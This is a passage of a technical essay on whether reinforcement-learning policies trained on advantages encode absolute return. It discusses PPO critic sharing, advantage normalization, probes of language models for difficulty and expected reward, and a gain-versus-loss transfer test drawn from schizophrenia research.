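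The features can't contain more information about return than the observations they come from. Since the shared network already kept 89.3%, better extraction could have added at most 12%, far less than the measured 37%. The calculation is rough because the figures are averages over games. The researchers also note that their estimator sometimes underestimates the information in high-dimensional observations, which would make C too high.

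A policy's behavior can change how much information observations contain about the return. Suppose a player starts on the near or far side of a river with equal probability and gets 1 point for reaching a goal. If a policy succeeds 75% of the time from the near side and 25% from the far side, knowing the side provides 0.19 bits of information about the return. If another policy always succeeds from the near side and never from the far side, knowing the side provides 1 bit. Both policies succeed half the time overall, and features that record only the side keep all the available information about the return in both cases.

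The critic may not be the cause of such a change. The agents with separate networks also scored higher, and a policy that plays more consistently makes returns easier to predict. The training schedules also differed, since the shared network made three passes over each batch, while the separate policy network made one and the separate critic made nine.

Experiments that changed only the critic's training give better evidence that the critic matters. Garcin and colleagues trained the critic with an added objective, MICo, which arranges its features so that distances between them reflect differences in value. In most cases, the policy then collected observations that contained more information about return, but the share of that information that PPO's policy kept did not change significantly.

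The most informative result on absolute return may be that the separate policy kept about 90% of the available information about return, even though it wasn't trained with a loss for predicting return. Its training did discard other information, such as which observations were consecutive. But an untrained network might also keep much of the return information in its input, so the 90% doesn't show that the policy learned to represent return from relative credit.

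Garcin and colleagues probably normalized the advantages, but their paper's list of settings, which includes return normalization for Procgen, doesn't mention it. They based their code on CleanRL, a collection of reinforcement learning programs. According to its documentation, all of CleanRL's PPO programs, including the one for Procgen, use the code-level details of OpenAI's reference code. A similar script in PettingZoo's *CleanRL* tutorial normalizes advantages by default. Either way, the experiment did not compare policies trained with and without advantage normalization.

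### Adding return information on purpose

Some algorithms deliberately train the policy's features to predict return. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2021) alternates between two phases of training. The main phase is much like PPO. In the auxiliary phase, an extra output on the policy network learns to predict returns by minimizing

(predicted return − target)² + β × KL(old policy ‖ new policy)

The KL term keeps the policy's behavior almost unchanged while its features learn to encode information about return. The features are trained on the critic's targets, which include the level of return in the critic's units. A policy trained this way can therefore represent absolute return even if its ordinary updates contain only relative credit.

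In experiments by Garcin and colleagues, this method scored well above PPO, which seems to conflict with their finding that PPO also improves when the policy stops sharing layers with the critic. They attribute the difference to the data. The auxiliary phase trains on the combined batches of 32 main phases, and when they varied the amount of data, scores and value information rose only with large, diverse batches.

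Diverse data matter because a network can predict return by identifying the training level and using that level's typical return, which doesn't help in a new level. The policy trained with the auxiliary phase kept 75.5% of the available information about which level it was in, compared with 52.3% for PPO's separate policy.

Policies that kept more information about return did not reliably play better. Adding the MICo objective to PPO's policy increased the share of value information the policy kept, from 90.1% to 98.6%, but MICo generally lowered scores. Training the policy to predict the game's dynamics usually reduced value information, but tended to improve scores when combined with phasic training.

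Raileanu and Fergus (2021) proposed training the policy network to predict advantages instead of values. This requires the features to encode how actions compare, but not the level of return. When Garcin and colleagues added advantage prediction to PPO's policy, the scores did not change noticeably. The policy kept 96.9% of the available value information, so predicting a relative quantity did not remove information about the level.

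### Normalization and an ignored key

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) compares policies trained with and without advantage normalization, but its experiments measure a different kind of information. In the simplest of its three small grid worlds, an agent must fetch a key at one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other. The agent observes its location and whether it has the key. It gets 1 point for opening the door with the key and 0 for opening it without the key, and it loses 0.01 points at every step.

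In training, the agent always starts near the key. A competent agent therefore has the key whenever it is close to the door, and can learn to go straight to the door without checking whether it has the key. Suau tested for this by starting the agent next to the door without the key.

PPO agents trained on advantages did well in this test, while those trained on plain Q-values did poorly. The same happened in the other two grid worlds and with REINFORCE. Suau also compared the policy's action probabilities with and without the key. Agents trained on Q-values came to ignore the key, but those trained on advantages kept using it.

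The agents trained on Q-values were less sensitive to the key than those trained on advantages, even though Q-values contain the level of return and advantages do not. For a policy that always goes right at the door, the key determines whether the return is about 1 or 0. Including the level of return in the training signal therefore made the policy less sensitive to information that predicts return. Suau attributes this to the overly committal updates that Chung and colleagues found with low baselines.

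Normalizing the advantages also made agents fail the test in the key task. To explain why, Suau derives a formula for the advantage when the critic ignores the key:

A(s,a) = (1 − P) × (Q(s,a) − Q_other)

P is the probability of this state-action pair among all those that look the same to the critic, and Q_other is the average Q-value of the others. The formula gives rarer pairs larger advantages. Suau hypothesizes that normalization removes this scaling.

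The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation as stated, because dividing a minibatch by one number preserves the ratios between its advantages. Suau calculated these values for the location next to the door:

| | Right, with key | Left, with key | Right, without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.305 | −0.033 | −0.695 |
| Policy that picks the best action 90% of the time | 0.006 | −0.044 | −0.994 |

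In a minibatch of 32 steps at this location, the size Suau used, the better policy might move right without the key once, right with it 28 times and left with it 3 times. Normalization then changes the advantage of moving right without the key from −0.994 to −5.55, and that of moving right with it from 0.006 to 0.21. Subtracting the mean changes the ratio between the two, but the rare mistake still gets about 27 times as much credit, in absolute size, as the habitual move.

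Almost no minibatch contains such a mistake, though, because this policy nearly always has the key when it reaches the door. A typical minibatch has 29 moves right and 3 moves left, all with the key. Normalization changes the advantage of a right move from 0.006 to 0.32 and that of a left move from −0.044 to −3.11. With raw advantages, the updates would shrink once the policy has learned to go right, but normalization enlarges them again. Each of these updates makes going right at this location more likely, and because the network uses the same weights with and without the key, this change can spread to the case where the agent has no key.

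The entropy bonus, which Suau gave a weight of 0.01, may add to the effect. Next to the door, the two actions differ by about 0.05 points when the agent has the key, so with raw advantages the earlier formula gives log-odds of 0.05/0.01 = 5. The policy would still make the worse move about once in 150 tries. Normalization divides the advantages by σ, which is about 0.015 in the typical minibatch, and this raises the log-odds to more than 300. The policy would then practically never leave its usual path, and would stop collecting the experiences that show why the key matters. Adam can also enlarge small raw updates, but it can't change their size relative to the entropy bonus.

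Real minibatches mix steps from the whole corridor, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Dividing by a constant chosen at the start of training would test this mechanism. If agents then kept using the key, the cause would be the changing divisor rather than rescaling itself. Suau designed the tasks to expose such habits and draws no conclusions about more complex tasks.

### Decodable information that the policy may not use

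Garcin and colleagues measured what can be decoded from a policy's features. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, also tested whether policies use the information that can be decoded. In the tasks, an agent tries to steer a hidden machine into a winning state. The machine reads one symbol per step. On average, the agent chooses half the symbols and the rest are random. The agent sees the symbols and the number of steps left, and gets 1 point if the machine ends in a winning state.

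In these tasks, the machine's state and the number of steps left determine the best achievable expected return. Suppose the agent wins if the sequence ends in 101, and one step is left. The agent chooses the last symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the symbol is random. If the last two symbols were 1 and 0, the chance of winning is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. After any other two symbols it is zero. A network that represents the state therefore has the information needed to compute this return, although Allchin probed only for the state.

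Allchin trained small recurrent networks with PPO, using GAE and normalized advantages. In a task that requires tracking the remainder when a binary number is divided by three, the policies earned 94% of the best possible reward. A linear probe identified the state with accuracy 36 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common state. Relative credit was evidently enough for the policies to learn a hidden quantity that matters for choosing actions.

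Policies could play poorly even when a probe succeeded. When the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe beat guessing by 62 points, but the policies earned only 41% of the best possible reward. They may not have used the state, or may have used it badly.

For the task ending in 101, Allchin edited the network's activations to represent a different state and checked whether the policy switched to the action that suited that state. It did in 4% to 47% of cases across five training runs, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. Three of the five policies therefore seemed to use the decodable state, while the other two showed no sign of it. In seven policies that Allchin had also trained to predict the state, the edits caused the switch in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits.

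The same method could test whether Procgen policies use their information about return. An experimenter would find the direction in the features that best predicts return, shift the features along it, and compare the resulting change in action probabilities with the change from a random shift. Some features that predict return, such as an enemy's position, also determine the best action for other reasons, so further tests would be needed to attribute a change in behavior to return itself.

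### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Information about expected reward in a trained language model may come from pretraining or from reinforcement learning, and finding it doesn't show which. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict problem difficulty from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. The difficulty ratings for competition mathematics and programming problems came from human results.

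The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty for some of these models, before and after instruction tuning (further training that makes a model follow requests). A value of 1 means the probe ordered the problems perfectly.

| Model | Mathematics, base | Mathematics, tuned | Programming, base | Programming, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.868 | 0.874 | 0.649 | 0.811 |
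| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.624 | 0.757 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.838 | 0.847 | 0.561 | 0.629 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.824 | 0.832 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Nearly all the decodable information about difficulty was there before tuning for mathematics, but tuning made difficulty noticeably easier to decode for programming. Some of that gain may come from the prompts, which used a chat format that suits tuned models better.

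Lugoloobi and Russell then trained Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B with Dr. GRPO, which leaves out division by the standard deviation. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. They trained new probes at every step, and those for human-rated difficulty stayed about as accurate or improved, mainly in the middle layers.

A second set of probes predicted difficulty ratings based on how often other language models solved each problem. These probes got worse during training, by up to 50% in the early and middle layers. Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that such ratings are a noisy signal that GRPO overwrites. The results come from a single training run, and neither rating measures the expected reward of the model in training, which rises as the model improves on the same problems.

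They also tested the effect of changing the representation of difficulty in the same model before reinforcement learning. Shifting the model's activations toward "easy" improved accuracy and shortened the answers. On one problem, the unmodified model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit, while the shifted model solved the problem. The shift also made the model write more Python code, so it may have worked by triggering a different way of solving problems rather than by changing an estimate of difficulty.

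In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) introduced POISE, an algorithm that replaces PPO's critic with a linear probe that predicts expected reward. The probe reads the policy's own activations at the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, along with measures of the model's uncertainty about each token. It learns to predict the average reward of other answers to the same prompt, so it estimates the prompt's value instead of checking one particular answer.

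Before using the probe in training, they compared it with a separate critic as large as the policy. The probe was competitive with the critic, and often more accurate, on four models with up to 120 billion parameters and on tasks from mathematics to tool use. Since the probe is only a linear readout, the models' activations must already have contained most of the information it needed. All four models had been through some post-training, so the comparison doesn't show whether that information came from pretraining or later stages.

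Choi and colleagues checked the probe every 40 steps of reinforcement learning against the average reward of eight new answers per prompt. Its accuracy stayed stable as the policy improved, so expected reward remained decodable throughout. But because POISE keeps retraining the probe on recent answers, the policy may have represented expected reward differently at different times. The policy had no loss for predicting reward, and its updates used only the difference between the reward and the probe's estimate.

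POISE also shows what happens when a baseline depends on the action. If the probe takes an answer as input and predicts that it is probably right, subtracting the probe's estimate removes credit the answer deserves. Choi and colleagues avoid this by generating two answers per prompt and using each to estimate the baseline for the other. When they used each answer to estimate its own baseline, the average score on seven mathematics tests fell from 50.1 to 40.7.

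Together, the two studies suggest that pretraining supplies much of the information about difficulty and that reinforcement learning with relative credit doesn't erase it. How much reinforcement learning adds is less clear. An experiment could test this by probing a base model for its own success rate, training one copy with correct rewards and another with the same rewards randomly reassigned among the answers, and then probing both copies. Any information that increased only in the first copy would come from learning what earns reward, not from further training in general.

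### A choice between two winners

Behavior can also show whether a policy has learned more than relative credit. Suppose an agent is trained on two pairs of pictures, repeatedly choosing one picture from a pair. In the gain pair, the better picture gives 1 point and the other 0. In the loss pair, the better picture gives 0 and the other −1. After training, the experimenter has the agent choose between the better pictures from each pair, without giving further rewards.

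| At the start, when each choice has probability 0.5 | Better picture, gain pair | Better picture, loss pair |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 1 | 0 |
| Value of the pair | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Advantage | +0.5 | +0.5 |

A policy that chooses by Q-value would pick the winner from the gain pair, but one that has learned only from advantages should be indifferent, because it has received the same credit for both pictures. Normalization wouldn't change this, because it gives equal advantages in a minibatch equal normalized values.

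Indifference is a weak prediction, since a confused policy would also choose at random. Uncertain outcomes allow a stronger one. Suppose the better picture in the gain pair wins a point 80% of the time and the other 20%, while the better picture in the loss pair loses a point 10% of the time and the other 90%. The better pictures now have Q-values of 0.8 and −0.1, so a policy that chooses by Q-value still prefers the gain picture. But the gap in Q-value is 0.6 within the gain pair and 0.8 within the loss pair, so relative credit should favor the loss picture.

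To estimate by how much, we can assume that the policy gives each picture one score and that all scores start equal. With βσ = 0.2 in the entropy formula, the log-odds within the pairs are 3 and 4, so the better pictures end up with scores of 1.5 and 2. In a direct choice between these two, the policy would pick the loss picture about 62% of the time.

The review *Mechanisms Underlying Motivational Dysfunction in Schizophrenia* describes how Gold and colleagues (2012) gave such a test to people with schizophrenia and healthy volunteers. Participants learned to choose between pairs of landscape pictures. In half the pairs the correct picture usually won money, and in the other half it usually prevented a loss. In a transfer phase, participants then chose between new combinations, including the most frequent winner and the picture that most often avoided a loss. *Probabalistic reinforcement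 learning impairments predict negative symptom severity and risk for conversion*, a 2025 study using the same task, explains that both pictures are linked to better-than-expected outcomes, but only the winner requires a representation of positive value.

Healthy volunteers chose the frequent winner significantly more often than the patients did. Gold and colleagues modeled the choices as a mixture of Q-learning, which learns a value for each option, and an actor-critic, which like PPO learns from errors relative to a critic's prediction. *COMPASS*, a paper on software for such models, reports that patients with prominent negative symptoms, such as loss of motivation, had lower values of the parameter for comparing gains with avoided losses. *Inability to Integrate Reward Information Contributes to Undervalued Rewards in Schizophrenia*, in Neuroscience News, describes a follow-up in which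 patients with severe motivational deficits again relied less on Q-learning. The modeled actor-critic's choices depended mainly on how likely a reward was and less on its size.

Patients with severe negative symptoms had also learned less from the most frequently rewarded pair, which alone could explain a weaker preference for the winner. The link to motivation is also uncertain, since *Deficits in reinforcement learning but no link to apathy* found learning problems in patients but no connection with apathy. Healthy people may not have relied on learned values at all. In the version used by *Value representation in youth psychopathology* (2026), the feedback was "Win!" for a gain and "Keep your money!" for an avoided loss, so participants could instead remember which picture came with which message.

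The test would be easier to interpret with a PPO policy, because an experimenter controls everything the network learns from. Training must never pair pictures from different contexts, since the policy could then learn a common ranking from relative credit, as in the game with 50 rooms. The experimenter would also have to assign the pictures at random in many training runs, because a network that has never seen two pictures together may prefer one for reasons unrelated to reward.

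Running the test on several kinds of agent would help locate the source of any preference. A Q-learning agent should choose the gain picture, which would show that the test works. A policy that shares layers with its critic, or one trained with an auxiliary phase, has access to absolute return in its features and might also choose the gain picture. If a policy with a separate critic did the same, relative credit would not fully explain what it had learned. If it preferred the loss picture in the version with uncertain outcomes, its choices would match relative credit, but a probe of its activations might still distinguish the gain context from the loss context.
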